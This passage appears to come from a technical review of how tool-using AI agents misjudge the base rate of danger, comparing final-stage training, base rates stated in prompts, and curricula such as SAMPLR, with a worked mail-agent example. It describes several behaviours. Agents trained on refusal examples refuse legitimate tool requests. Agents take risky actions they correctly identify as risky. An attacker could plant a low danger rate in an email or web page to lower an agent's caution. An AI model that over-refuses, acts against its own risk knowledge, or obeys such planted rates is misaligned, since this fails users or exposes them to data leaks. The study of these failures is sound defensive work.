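Across all the training orders, changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to one downward-sloping line, which accounted for 77% of the variation (R² of 0.77). The two scores were almost unrelated in the training records (R² of 0.01), so the trade-off did not come from the scores themselves. Some of the models that produced those records, such as GPT-5.1, did well on both measures. Training on the average of the two scores only moved the models to another point on the line, although it had far fewer pairs to learn from. A last stage that moves an agent along such a line acts much like a change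 of threshold, and doesn't make the agent better at telling risky actions from safe ones.

### Why chat models lost more

Plaut had expected helpfulness training to undo most of the safety gain, as it had in chat models. According to Plaut's survey of earlier work, Qi and colleagues (2024) removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with a few harmful examples, and found that further training on harmless data also weakened safety, though by less. A 2024 study by He and colleagues examined which harmless examples do the most damage, and Li and colleagues (2025) found that training models to reason step by step can make the problem worse. Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that helpfulness training also reduced safety in agents that search the web, again without harmful data.

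All of these studies, including the one on search agents, count a model as safe if it declines harmful requests. Refusing is the opposite of helping, so helpfulness training works directly against it. ToolEmu instead mostly rewards precautions that also help the user, such as checking a patient's records or asking for a missing dose. Plaut hypothesizes that safety training may leave an agent near a local optimum for helpfulness, where small changes bring little gain. However, the downward-sloping line shows that safety and helpfulness overlap only partly.

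The experiments don't test a last stage on data where dangers appear at their natural frequency. Plaut's second stage rewarded helpfulness on the same risky tasks as the first, so the agents kept practicing in risky situations. An agent that meets one danger in 1,000 episodes could forget much more.

The starting models were also not cautious enough, whereas an agent that has seen too much danger is too cautious. All 19 open models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety, and they typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. They needed more caution, so it was good that the caution they gained lasted through later training. If an agent is already too cautious, a last stage that leaves 84% of its added caution in place has mostly failed. Plaut also tested only one benchmark and one training method, on models well behind the best available.

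### A short stage that made agents act more readily

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, changed how readily an agent acts, which is closer to correcting a danger prior. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on simulated office tasks and public records of tool use. About 16% of the examples began without a tool call, and several hundred contained stock refusals, such as a claim to lack the necessary tool. On a separate test of 400 simple requests that needed a tool, the trained model answered 374 without calling one, while the original model had called a tool every time.

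The gradient argument implies that predictions should match the training frequencies on average over the training data. It doesn't cover other kinds of requests, and on those a minority of examples led the model to refuse nearly everything. The problem didn't show up on the simulated office tasks, 99% of which the model solved. Filtering out the refusals restored most of the lost accuracy, but the model then correctly declined 75% of unsuitable requests, compared with 89% for the original model.

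In another experiment, Kovalenko and Redchych trained the filtered model for 300 more steps, half on ordinary examples and half on 996 pairs that favoured a tool call over a refusal. The model became more accurate on requests that needed a tool, by 3 to 4 percentage points on some tests, but it correctly declined only 36% of unsuitable requests. A model that spent the 300 steps on ordinary examples alone declined 77.5% and showed no measurable change from the extra training. A short stage can therefore greatly change how readily an agent acts without improving its judgement.

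The agents' caution also depended on which tools they had trained with. On the office tasks, training eliminated nearly all unconfirmed deletions and messages. But in a simulated shop with unfamiliar tools, the original model made 7 unconfirmed purchases, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks, while the versions trained on the two data mixes made 24 and 37. These agents started from a general-purpose model rather than one trained on danger-heavy data, but the result suggests that a last stage should include every kind of tool the agent will use.

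### Training on whole episodes

Unlike a fixed constant, a last stage doesn't require the developer to work out where to apply the correction when an agent makes many linked decisions. Complete episodes already contain the right base rate for every step. With one dangerous action in every 1,000 ten-action episodes, as in the earlier example, the model's estimate of danger for each action will drift towards 1 in 10,000.

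However, an agent that imitates recorded episodes learns how often to stop, which isn't the same as how often danger occurs. If the people in the records stop at every warning sign, they stop in 5% of the mail agent's episodes, though only 0.1% are dangerous. Along with the base rate, the agent learns these people's view of how bad it is to miss a danger compared with stopping needlessly, and the developer can't change one without retraining the other.

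The records also have to cover what the agent will do after the correction. An overcautious agent's own episodes contain few of the later steps of a task, so the developer would need to collect new episodes from the retrained agent. The developer would also need to test the agent from before and after retraining on the same held-out set of dangerous episodes. If the retrained agent misses more of them, the developer should compare the two at equal false alarm rates, because a lower danger prior produces more misses even when the agent can still tell danger from safety as well as before.

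## Telling a language model the base rate in its prompt

Adding a sentence such as "danger occurs in 1 of 1,000 such tasks" to the agent's prompt is far easier than running a last training stage, which requires thousands of recorded episodes and access to the model's weights. The sentence is also easy to edit when the base rate changes. But it corrects the danger prior only if the agent gives the stated rate its proper weight and stops relying on the rate it learned in training. Some recent models can weight a base rate correctly when the prompt contains every number needed for the calculation. There seems to be no published test of whether a stated danger rate changes what a tool-using agent does.

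### Stated biases and observed coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used coin flips in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* because the right answer is known exactly. They tested small open models, including versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Some were base models, trained only to continue text, and others were instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests. They wrote 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favoured heads.

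The researchers then added a sentence of the form "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." This had little effect on the base models, which generally still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better but were still biased towards heads. They came closest to the stated rate when it was 0% or 100%. A model can match those two rates by always giving the same answer, so this is weak evidence that a prompt can correct estimates of rare danger. Size made no substantial difference in a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

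Showing the models a sequence of flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips significantly improved the estimates of Llama 3.1 8B, but even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias. The models also gave recent flips more weight. Gupta and colleagues showed them 100 flips in which the chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through, and fitted a Bayesian estimate in which each flip's weight is multiplied by a factor γ with every later flip. A γ of 1 would weight all flips equally. The fitted value was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version, and ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 over all the models.

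With such a discount, the weights of all past flips add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), or about eight flips for Llama 3.1 8B and two for the instruction-tuned version. If an agent discounted example episodes in the same way, a long run of safe ones would push its estimate of the danger rate almost to zero. A single dangerous episode would then raise the estimate to 1 − γ, which is 12% for the first model and 53% for the second. Neither could settle on 1 in 1,000. (The fit comes from sequences in which the bias changed, so the models may discount less when it is stable.)

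Even an agent that weighed all examples equally would need a great many to learn how rare danger is. If 1 in 1,000 episodes is dangerous, 20 episodes drawn at random contain no danger 98% of the time. An agent that initially treated every possible rate as equally likely would estimate 1 in 22 after 20 safe episodes, and would need 998 safe episodes to reach 1 in 1,000. If the developer makes one of the 20 episodes dangerous to show the agent what danger looks like, the examples imply a rate fifty times too high. The developer therefore has to state the rate when danger is rare, even though models respond better to examples.

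### Combining a stated rate with evidence

In the coin experiment, the correct answer is the stated bias, but an agent has to combine the base rate with what it observes. Giving the base rate too little weight is called base-rate neglect, which psychologists documented in people long before language models existed.

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, found that early chatbots were inconsistent on a textbook problem about the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram. ChatGPT-3.5 solved it in March 2023 but failed in August, while Google's Bard failed in March but solved it in August. GPT-4, which they tested only in August, solved it. All three failed when the researchers removed the numbers from the problem but still asked for a numerical answer. These were single answers to a famous puzzle, and they are weak evidence about current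 models.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, collected 420 responses from each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The prompt described a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated the chance that each was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that one of them had recently performed surgery. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. The researchers used these estimates to calculate what the second answer should have been.

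Both models came close to the calculated answers, but the test hardly depended on the base rate. In 99% to 100% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the posterior 100% whatever the prior. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when it gave the likelihoods first, but the median was 95% when it gave them last. If an agent similarly judged that a warning sign never appears in safe episodes, no base rate stated in its prompt could lower its estimate of the danger.

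Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tested six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, on criminal trials from the records of London's Old Bailey. Each model acted as the court and judged the defendant's guilt over three rounds, seeing the same evidence with either the most or the least incriminating items first. A perfect Bayesian would end with the same belief in both cases. The large models came fairly close, though the order still had some effect when the prompt gave no updating rule. Their beliefs correlated moderately with posteriors calculated from separate ratings of the evidence. When the prompt specified a rule, such as Bayes' rule, the large models could follow it reliably, but the small ones often failed. Reinforcement learning on such rules cut the small models' errors by 26.5% in settings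 they had not trained on.

The best results come from prompts that supply every probability the model needs. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented eight classes of protein and gave models the base rate of each class and the exact probabilities linking classes to measurements. After each of up to six measurements, the model had to state the probability of every class. None of the five open models was accurate when it had to answer immediately. Three of them could also write out intermediate steps before answering, and their answers were then almost exact. In a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results, but it came close to the correct answers once it could run code.

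A reasoning model can use a stated base rate correctly, at least when the likelihoods are stated too. A working agent's prompt rarely includes the likelihoods, because nobody has measured how often each suspicious detail appears in safe and dangerous episodes. A developer could ask the model only for a likelihood ratio and have ordinary software multiply it by the prior odds. This would make the arithmetic reliable, but if the model estimated one of the likelihoods at exactly 0%, the ratio would be zero or undefined, and the base rate would have no effect.

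### The proportional-odds test

A developer can check whether a model uses the stated rate without knowing any likelihoods. The base rate enters Bayes' rule as a factor in the odds, so changing it should change the posterior odds by the same factor whatever the evidence is. A rate of 1 in 10 means odds of 1 to 9, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. Going from the first to the second should therefore divide the odds of danger by 999/9, or 111. These are the correct answers for the mail agent:

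| Stated rate per episode | Posterior with the sign | Posterior without the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 5.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 0.53% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.05% |

From the top row to the bottom, the posterior falls by 52 percentage points in one column and about 5 in the other, but the odds fall by a factor of 111 in both. Measuring errors in percentage points, as Gupta and colleagues did for coins, would therefore make some large errors in the odds look small. If the correct probability is 0.1%, an estimate of 2% is off by less than two percentage points, but its odds are twenty times too high.

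Cheng and colleagues use a formula from the economist David Grether that turns the test into a measurement. For two possibilities it becomes

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

A correct reasoner has α = β = 1, and an α below 1 is base-rate neglect. If the developer plots the log-odds of the model's answers against the log-odds of the stated rates, the slope is α. Lowering the stated rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 divides the odds in the model's answer by only about 10 if α = 0.5, and by about 12,000 if α = 2.

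The closest published experiment is in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026). Six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The prompt stated that AI had written about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts, and Laubrock calculated the log-odds of the two answers from the models' next-word probabilities. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of the AI answer by 16. The base models multiplied them by between 1.2 and 4 on average, which corresponds to an α of 0.06 to 0.51. After further training as assistants, five of the six models overreacted, with an α of 1.3 to 3.9, and the largest overreaction multiplied the odds by about 56,000.

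For an agent, overreacting to the stated base rate is more dangerous than underreacting. If an α of 3.9 also applied between base rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, the sentence stating the rate would divide the odds of danger by about 100 million, and the agent would dismiss almost any warning. This is an extrapolation, because Laubrock tested no rate below 20%.

The size of the overreaction also depended on wording. When the sentence named the share of human texts first, the trained version of Gemma 3 4B multiplied the odds by about 270 instead of 42,000. Part of the excess is general overconfidence, because the trained models also gave more extreme log-odds for the texts. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature, as for refusal tokens, would remove that part. The models answered without reasoning first, so a reasoning agent might do better.

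A developer could also borrow the design of *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), which used 4,580 snapshots of patients at risk of needing mechanical ventilation. Only the earlier risk estimate in the prompt changed, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, which gave 22,900 responses. But an earlier estimate may rest partly on evidence that the prompt repeats, in which case the model's odds should not change in full proportion to the odds in that estimate. A base rate is easier to interpret because it describes the population rather than the patient.

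For danger, the test could run as follows:

1. Collect situations with weak, moderate and strong evidence of danger.
2. Present each one with stated rates of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and change nothing else.
3. Ask for the answer in the form "1 in how many", because models tend to round small percentages.
4. Plot the log-odds and check that the slope is close to 1 in every situation.
5. Repeat with several wordings of the sentence.

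Each question needs its own conversation, or the model can adjust its previous answer. This makes the test harder but also more relevant, because agents usually handle separate tasks in separate conversations. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. When the questions shared a conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke the rules in 10% of scenarios.

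*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) scores models by how well their updates correlate with the expected ones. This is a weaker test than measuring the slope between them, because a model could score perfectly even if each update were only a tenth as large as it should be.

The slope does not measure whether the answers are too high or too low overall. Suppose the mail agent sees the sign and answers 99.9% when the stated rate is 1 in 10, and 91% when it is 1 in 1,000. The odds have fallen by a factor of 111, as they should, but the second answer should be 1%. To detect such an error, the developer needs some situations with known likelihoods, or real outcomes to compare the answers with.

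### From answers to actions

An agent that gives the right probability may still take the wrong action. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and Li, 2025) found that agents correctly answered more than 98% of direct questions about whether an action was dangerous. They were much worse at recognising the same risks in records of actual tasks, and when they carried out tasks, they avoided the risky action less than 26% of the time. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops tests of whether a model's stated probabilities match its decisions. A developer who states a base rate in the prompt should likewise test both the agent's stated probabilities and its decisions.

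The factor of 111 doesn't apply to the share of runs in which an agent stops, because that share is not the agent's probability of danger. Instead, the developer can lower the stated rate step by step and record where the agent switches from stopping to carrying on. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the mail agent should switch at a stated rate of about 1 in 500 when it sees the sign and about 1 in 27 when it does not. The odds at these two points differ by a factor of 19, the ratio of the two likelihood ratios. This factor is the same whatever threshold the agent uses, so the developer can test how the agent uses the base rate without knowing how it weighs the two errors. The method can't detect an agent that exaggerates the base rate and the evidence equally.

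The developer's test of the agent should also include situations from later in an episode, because the agent might use a stated danger rate at its first action but stop using it once the first tool results arrive. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examined models that choose a series of experiments, and found that prior information helped on average but unreliably. The models' beliefs suggested that the first results overwrote most of the prior.

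### Wording the sentence

The statement "Danger occurs in 1 of 1,000 cases" doesn't specify whether a case is an action or an episode. If the rate is per episode but the agent reads it as per action, it will expect danger in about 1 in 100 ten-action episodes, which is ten times too often. "About 1 in 1,000 complete tasks contains an attempt to make you leak data" is clearer. It also specifies the type of danger, which matters because an agent may face planted instructions, malicious users and honest requests with harmful side effects, all at different rates.

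The prompt also has to say which population the rate describes. Suppose a developer looks only at episodes in which someone asked to forward a file to an outside address, finds that 1% were dangerous, and puts that figure in the prompt. The 1% already reflects the request. If the agent treats it as a base rate and applies the likelihood ratio of 10, it counts the request twice and estimates 9%. A rate from one customer's mail may also be wrong for another's.

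Giving the base rate as a count may work better than giving it as a percentage. According to *CogBias* (2026), earlier research found that describing a problem in counts of cases reduces base-rate neglect in both people and language models. An agent that reads "Of the last 10,000 tasks, 10 were dangerous" can also see how much evidence supports the rate.

Stating a rate is different from telling the agent to be less careful. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 models on the 144 ToolEmu tasks and found that explicit instructions on when to quit made agents substantially safer, even with no information about how common danger was. So if an agent stops less often after reading that danger is rare, it may have used the number or taken the sentence as encouragement to carry on.

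Two checks can separate these explanations. The first is to show the agent an obvious attack. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 should make almost no difference when the evidence of danger is overwhelming, so an agent that ignores the attack after being told the rate has become careless. The second is to attach the rate to an irrelevant population, such as the tasks of a different kind of agent at another company. If caution falls as much as it did with the relevant rate, the agent is responding to the tone of the sentence. When the developer wants to change how the agent weighs errors, it is better to say that separately, for example by stating that missing a danger is about 50 times as bad as stopping needlessly.

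The effect of a stated base rate can also depend on who states it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's estimates when the prompt contained only neutral evidence, when it added a third party's opinion, and when it attributed that opinion to the user. It found that models shifted towards the user's view by more than the evidence justified. An attacker could exploit this by writing that such requests are almost always harmless. The developer should therefore state the rate in the system prompt, which users and web pages can't normally edit, and test whether a conflicting rate in an email or on a web page changes what the agent does.

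## A driving agent trained on roads with hidden ice

A developer who trains an agent in a simulator can correct how much danger the agent expects during training. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, develop this approach for a car on roads that are occasionally icy, where the ice is hard to spot in advance. If the car practises mostly on icy roads, it may come to expect ice everywhere and drive slowly in fair weather. Unlike a fraud model or an image classifier, the car makes a long series of decisions, each affecting what it encounters next.

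In this case a curriculum changes how often ice appears. A curriculum is a program that chooses which simulated situations, called levels, the agent practises on. This one, Robust Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), tests the agent on random levels without training it, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on those. Regret is the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score there. Agents tend to learn faster this way, but the stored levels may not contain ice at its natural rate.

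### When a shifted base rate changes the best action

The curriculum has changed how often each condition occurs in training, so the frequencies no longer match those the car meets in use. Jiang and colleagues call this mismatch "curriculum-induced covariate shift". It often does no harm. If the car could see ice, it would slow down for ice and speed up on dry road, however common ice had been in training.

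The reason lies in how the value of an action depends on the base rate. Given everything the agent has observed so far, the value is proportional to a sum over the possible conditions:

sum of (base rate of the condition × probability of the observations under it × value of the action under it)

If the observations fit only one condition, the other terms are zero and the best action doesn't depend on the base rate. So, as with the mail agent, a shift can change the best policy only where the observations leave the condition uncertain. This assumes that training includes every condition that occurs in use.

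The agent may also stay uncertain because finding out is too much trouble. The mail agent could phone every sender who asks for a file, but a company probably wouldn't want it to.

The simplest correction is to let the curriculum choose everything except the hidden condition, and to draw that condition at its true rate. The curriculum then picks tracks with difficult bends, but the ice is placed at random. Jiang and colleagues call this "naive grounding". It keeps the prior right, but the car rarely practises on very icy roads, so dangerous examples are scarce again.

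### Practising on ice without learning that it is common

Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR) lets the curriculum choose icy roads, but calculates what the agent learns from them as if ice were as common as in reality. It uses two simulators:

1. The curriculum picks a road where the agent has a lot to learn, and the car drives it in the first simulator.
2. At every step, the program copies the car's exact physical state into the second simulator.
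3. The program works out how icy this road probably is, from the true base rate and the ice the car has already crossed. It then redraws the ice on all the track ahead in the second simulator.
4. The second simulator carries out the car's action and returns a next state and a reward.
5. The agent learns from that simulated next state and reward. The program also uses them to update the road's regret score.

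In the experiment, each road has its own chance of ice per tile of track, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, which has a mean of 1/16, or about 6%. After the car has crossed some tiles, the expected chance of ice on the next one is

(1 + icy tiles crossed) / (16 + all tiles crossed)

If 8 of the first 20 tiles were icy, this gives 25%. Had all 20 been dry, it would give 3%.

The learning algorithm then compares the agent's forecast of future reward with the simulated outcome:

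error = simulated reward + γ × forecast from the simulated next state − forecast from the present state

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. A positive error makes the action more likely in future. (The paper prints the two forecasts with their signs reversed, apparently by mistake.)

If the curriculum picks an episode with an attack for the mail agent, and the agent forwards the file after the warning sign appears, ordinary training would always penalise it for a leak. SAMPLR would instead redraw whether there is an attack, using the realistic posterior probability of 1%, so the agent would see a leak in 1 of 100 such updates and a harmless email in the other 99. The developer could then train the agent on the warning sign as often as they liked without teaching it that the sign usually means danger.

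The base rate enters through the posterior for the whole history, so the program counts it once, however many steps the episode has. If the agent becomes less cautious and reaches new situations, the program calculates a posterior for those too, so the correction adapts to the agent's behaviour.

Developers can also correct the updates by weighting them. *FIRE* (2022) trains a system to move and back up computing services when servers may fail. It makes rare failures more frequent in training, then multiplies each update by the outcome's true probability divided by its probability in training. If failures have a true probability of 1 in 1,000 but make up half of the training outcomes, a failure gets a weight of 0.002 and an ordinary outcome a weight of 1.998. On average, weighting gives the same update as redrawing the outcome, and it needs no second simulator. But if the danger depends on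 a hidden condition, the true probability changes with what the agent has seen, so the developer needs the same posterior as in SAMPLR.

### Requirements and guarantees

SAMPLR needs the true base rate and a simulator that can be reset to an exact state. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers without such a simulator could train a model of the environment instead, and that those who don't know the base rate could estimate it from real samples. They warn that a biased estimate would produce a biased agent.

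The posterior was easy to calculate for ice because the simulator records which tiles are icy and each road's tiles are independent once its ice rate is fixed. For the mail agent, the program would need the probability of an attack given every email and tool result so far, which is what the agent is supposed to learn to estimate. A developer could calculate this probability for a scripted environment with a few known warning signs, but free text would require another model to estimate it, and the agent would learn that model's errors.

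Jiang and colleagues prove that an agent optimal on SAMPLR's updates takes the action that is best at realistic base rates after every history that occurs in training. An agent that remembers its history can choose its action separately for each one. The frequency of a history in training therefore doesn't matter, as long as the history occurs and the simulated outcomes that follow it are realistic.

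A second result concerns rare roads. If the curriculum has found the roads where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy, and the agent is within ε of the best policy there, then it is within ε on every road. Training on random roads can guarantee only that the average shortfall is at most ε, so on a type of road that makes up 1 in 1,000, the shortfall could be as large as 1,000ε. In both results, the best policy doesn't know where the ice is, so even it may start too fast on a very icy road.

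The proofs assume that training reaches an optimum, which is not certain for neural networks. They also assume that the agent can use its whole history. The car in the experiment can't keep track of how much ice it has crossed, because its network processes one picture at a time and has no memory. It has to learn a level of caution that averages over many histories, and the curriculum makes icy histories more common. SAMPLR could therefore leave the car somewhat too cautious, even with a perfect posterior.

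### Choosing between two fruits

The first experiment used a game in which the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors on the way, and eats an apple or a banana in the last room. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and the agent can't tell which. A correct apple earns 3 points, a correct banana earns 10, and the wrong fruit earns nothing. The apple is correct on 70% of levels.

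Always eating the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points on average, and always eating the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, so the banana is the better choice even though it is usually wrong. The apple becomes better only when it is correct on more than 10/13, or 77%, of levels, so a curriculum that raised its share from 70% to 80% would reverse the best choice. The threshold depends on the two payoffs, just as the threshold for caution depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

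An agent that knew the correct fruit would earn 5.1 points on average, 2.1 more than any agent could average without knowing it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such a gap irreducible regret. PLR selects for regret, which favors repeatedly changing the correct fruit to whichever one the agent isn't choosing.

Jiang and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps, with ten runs per method. Under the uncorrected curriculum, the share of levels where the apple was the correct fruit swung widely, and agents got the worst results. Agents trained on random levels saw the right share but struggled with the rooms, and levelled off at about 1 point. When the curriculum controlled the rooms and the apple stayed correct in 70% of levels, agents solved levels with more rooms and learned to eat the banana. SAMPLR reduces to this simpler method here because the correct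 fruit affects nothing before the final reward.

The experiment shows that changing the frequency of a hidden condition can spoil an agent's decisions. But the frequency kept changing during the experiment, whereas in a fixed set of danger-heavy episodes the base rate is stable and too high. Jiang and colleagues also found that the harm shrank when the apple's true share was 50% or 30%, which are further from the threshold.

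### Driving on black ice

The second experiment tested the driving example. Ice tiles had no friction, so the car could not accelerate or brake on them. The ice was also invisible in the pictures. The car earned 1,000 points for covering a whole track, minus a small penalty for each step. Jiang and colleagues trained ten cars per method for 5 million steps, then tested them on Formula 1 tracks that were longer and more complex than the training tracks. The table gives mean returns with standard errors.

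| Ice per tile in the test | Random roads | Uncorrected curriculum | Curriculum with ice at its true rate | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, about 6% on average | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

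The harm from a wrong prior is clearest in the comparison between the two versions of PLR, which differ only in whether the curriculum also controls the ice. At realistic ice rates, letting the curriculum control the ice lowered the return by 75 points (12%), more than three standard errors. The uncorrected curriculum also did worse than random roads, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

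However, the uncorrected curriculum exposed the car to less ice than the other methods did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that PLR selected ice-free roads more often because they allow higher returns and therefore higher regret. The returns fit this account, since these cars had the lowest mean return at every ice rate, whereas an overcautious car should lose points on ordinary roads but do comparatively well on icy ones. So the experiment shows that a wrong prior does harm, but it doesn't show the overcaution that motivated the experiment.

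SAMPLR exposed its cars to more ice than the other methods did, but at realistic ice rates they still did as well as cars trained with ice at its true rate. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train agents on frequent danger without hurting their performance under normal conditions. But none of the four methods trained cars on equally icy roads without SAMPLR's correction, so the extra ice might have done no harm anyway.

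On very icy roads, SAMPLR had the highest mean return at every ice level. Jiang and colleagues report significant improvements at 40% and 60% ice (p < 0.001) and at 80% (p < 0.05). A simple t-test on the means and standard errors in the table gives weaker evidence that SAMPLR beats training on random roads, with p-values of about 0.04, 0.02 and 0.14 respectively. The improvements at 40% and 60% are probably real, but the one at 80% may not be.

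Under the assumed distribution, only about 1 road in 2,100 has ice on at least 40% of its tiles. SAMPLR scores 120 points higher on those roads than the simpler method of drawing ice at its true rate, but this adds less than a tenth of a point to the average. The gain would matter much more if a crash were far worse than losing the points for the rest of the track. Each SAMPLR training run also took 42 hours, compared with 24 for each of the other methods, so with equal computing time the others could have trained 75% longer. Drawing a hidden danger at its true rate is the better choice if the danger is common enough to learn from at that rate.

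### Later work on curricula and caution

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with SAMPLR, examines curricula that get stuck on irreducible regret. In its example, an agent has to turn left or right in a maze without knowing where the goal is. Its regret on this task can't fall below 1.0, while ordinary mazes that it could still learn to solve have a regret of at most 0.9, so a curriculum that selects only for the highest regret keeps choosing the guessing task. The paper proposes holding the agent's behaviour fixed on the levels already covered, then looking for regret in the rest. SAMPLR avoids this problem in theory because it compares the agent with the best policy that lacks the hidden information. But in practice it estimates regret from forecast errors, which may stay high wherever outcomes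 are random.

Curricula can also interfere with learning in ways unrelated to the prior. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents with PLR on simulated physics tasks. In the most complex tasks, the networks' weights grew, and their forecasts became worse at ranking outcomes. Limiting the size of the weights greatly improved returns on those tasks, even with the same curriculum. Some of the harm in the fruit task may likewise have come from unstable training as the correct fruit kept changing, rather than from a wrong belief about which fruit was correct.

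Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, argue that cars also become too cautious when they train on crashes that no driver could avoid. If every action ends in the same large penalty, the car can't learn which manoeuvre would have helped. A rule-based expert driver could not solve about 4% of the scenarios from a standard generator, and further training of the generator cut this to 0.13%. Correcting the base rate would not remove this problem, because even a car with the right prior learns nothing useful from a crash it can't avoid. Their method still favours scenarios in which the car is likely to fail, so it doesn't restore natural frequencies.

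*DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) addresses the requirement that is hardest to meet for agents, direct access to the true distribution of levels. The paper notes that SAMPLR needs this access but developers rarely have it. DRED instead starts from a sample of real levels, 512 in the experiment, and trains a generative model to produce similar ones. The agent practises on both the real and generated levels. In a navigation task, it achieved 1.2 times the return of the next best method on new levels. Curricula that generated levels without using this sample did poorly, even on the original 512.

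DRED keeps the training levels close to the real ones but doesn't correct the agent's updates for the shift that remains. It also can't estimate how often danger occurs from a sample that contains none. If danger occurs in 1 in 1,000 episodes, a random sample of 512 would contain none about 60% of the time.

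## A worked example of an agent making twenty tool calls

To calculate what each correction does over a whole episode, suppose the mail agent has a job that takes twenty tool calls. The first nineteen only read emails and files, and the twentieth sends a file to an outside address. Each episode is either dangerous or safe from the start, and in a dangerous episode the address belongs to an attacker. Half of the training episodes were dangerous, but only 1 in 1,000 real episodes is.

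Before the last call, the agent can send the file, stop or check. Sending the file in a dangerous episode carries a loss of 1,000. Stopping carries a loss of 5, because somebody else has to finish the job. A check, such as phoning the person who asked for the file, carries a loss of 1 and always reveals whether there is danger. After checking, the agent stops if there is danger and sends the file if there is none.

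Any of the nineteen results may contain a warning sign, which appears in 1% of results in dangerous episodes and 0.1% in safe ones, so its likelihood ratio is 10, as before. A result without the sign barely changes the odds of danger, and even nineteen in a row lower them by only 16%. The beliefs below omit this effect.

### The best action at each belief

If p is the agent's belief that the episode is dangerous, the average costs are

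- act: 1,000p
- check: 1 + 5p
- stop: 5

An agent minimizes its expected loss by acting when p is below 1/995 (about 0.1%), checking when p is between that and 80%, and stopping when p is above 80%. The table shows the results of this rule for an agent that starts from the training base rate and for one that starts from the real base rate.

| Warnings seen | Uncorrected belief | Resulting action | Corrected belief | Resulting action |
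|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Check | 0.1% | Act |
| 1 | 91% | Stop | 1% | Check |
| 2 | 99% | Stop | 9% | Check |
| 3 | 99.9% | Stop | 50% | Check |
| 4 | 99.99% | Stop | 91% | Stop |

After one warning, the uncorrected agent stops at a cost of 5, while the corrected agent checks at an average cost of 1.05. The corrected agent still investigates every warning, but it needs four before it stops without asking anyone.

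In a million real episodes, 1,000 are dangerous. At least one warning appears in 174 of these and in about 18,800 safe ones. The uncorrected agent stops in these roughly 19,000 episodes and checks in the rest, with an average loss of 1.08 per episode. The corrected agent checks when there is a warning and sends the file when there isn't, with an average loss of 0.85.

The saving is small given that the prior was 500 times too high, and the corrected agent allows 826 leaks that the uncorrected agent would have prevented. At these costs, accepting the leaks is only slightly better than preventing them, which would take about 981,000 checks. If more than about 1 in 840 real episodes were dangerous, the best agent would check every time. A developer would therefore have to know the base rate to within about a fifth to be sure that the corrected agent should skip the check.

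The correction matters far more when no check is available. The uncorrected agent would then stop in every episode, for a loss of 5, while the corrected agent would stop only after a warning, for an average loss of 0.92. A reliable check that adds little loss therefore prevents most of the harm from a wrong prior, and adding one may help a developer more than estimating the base rate better.

### When correcting the belief is exact

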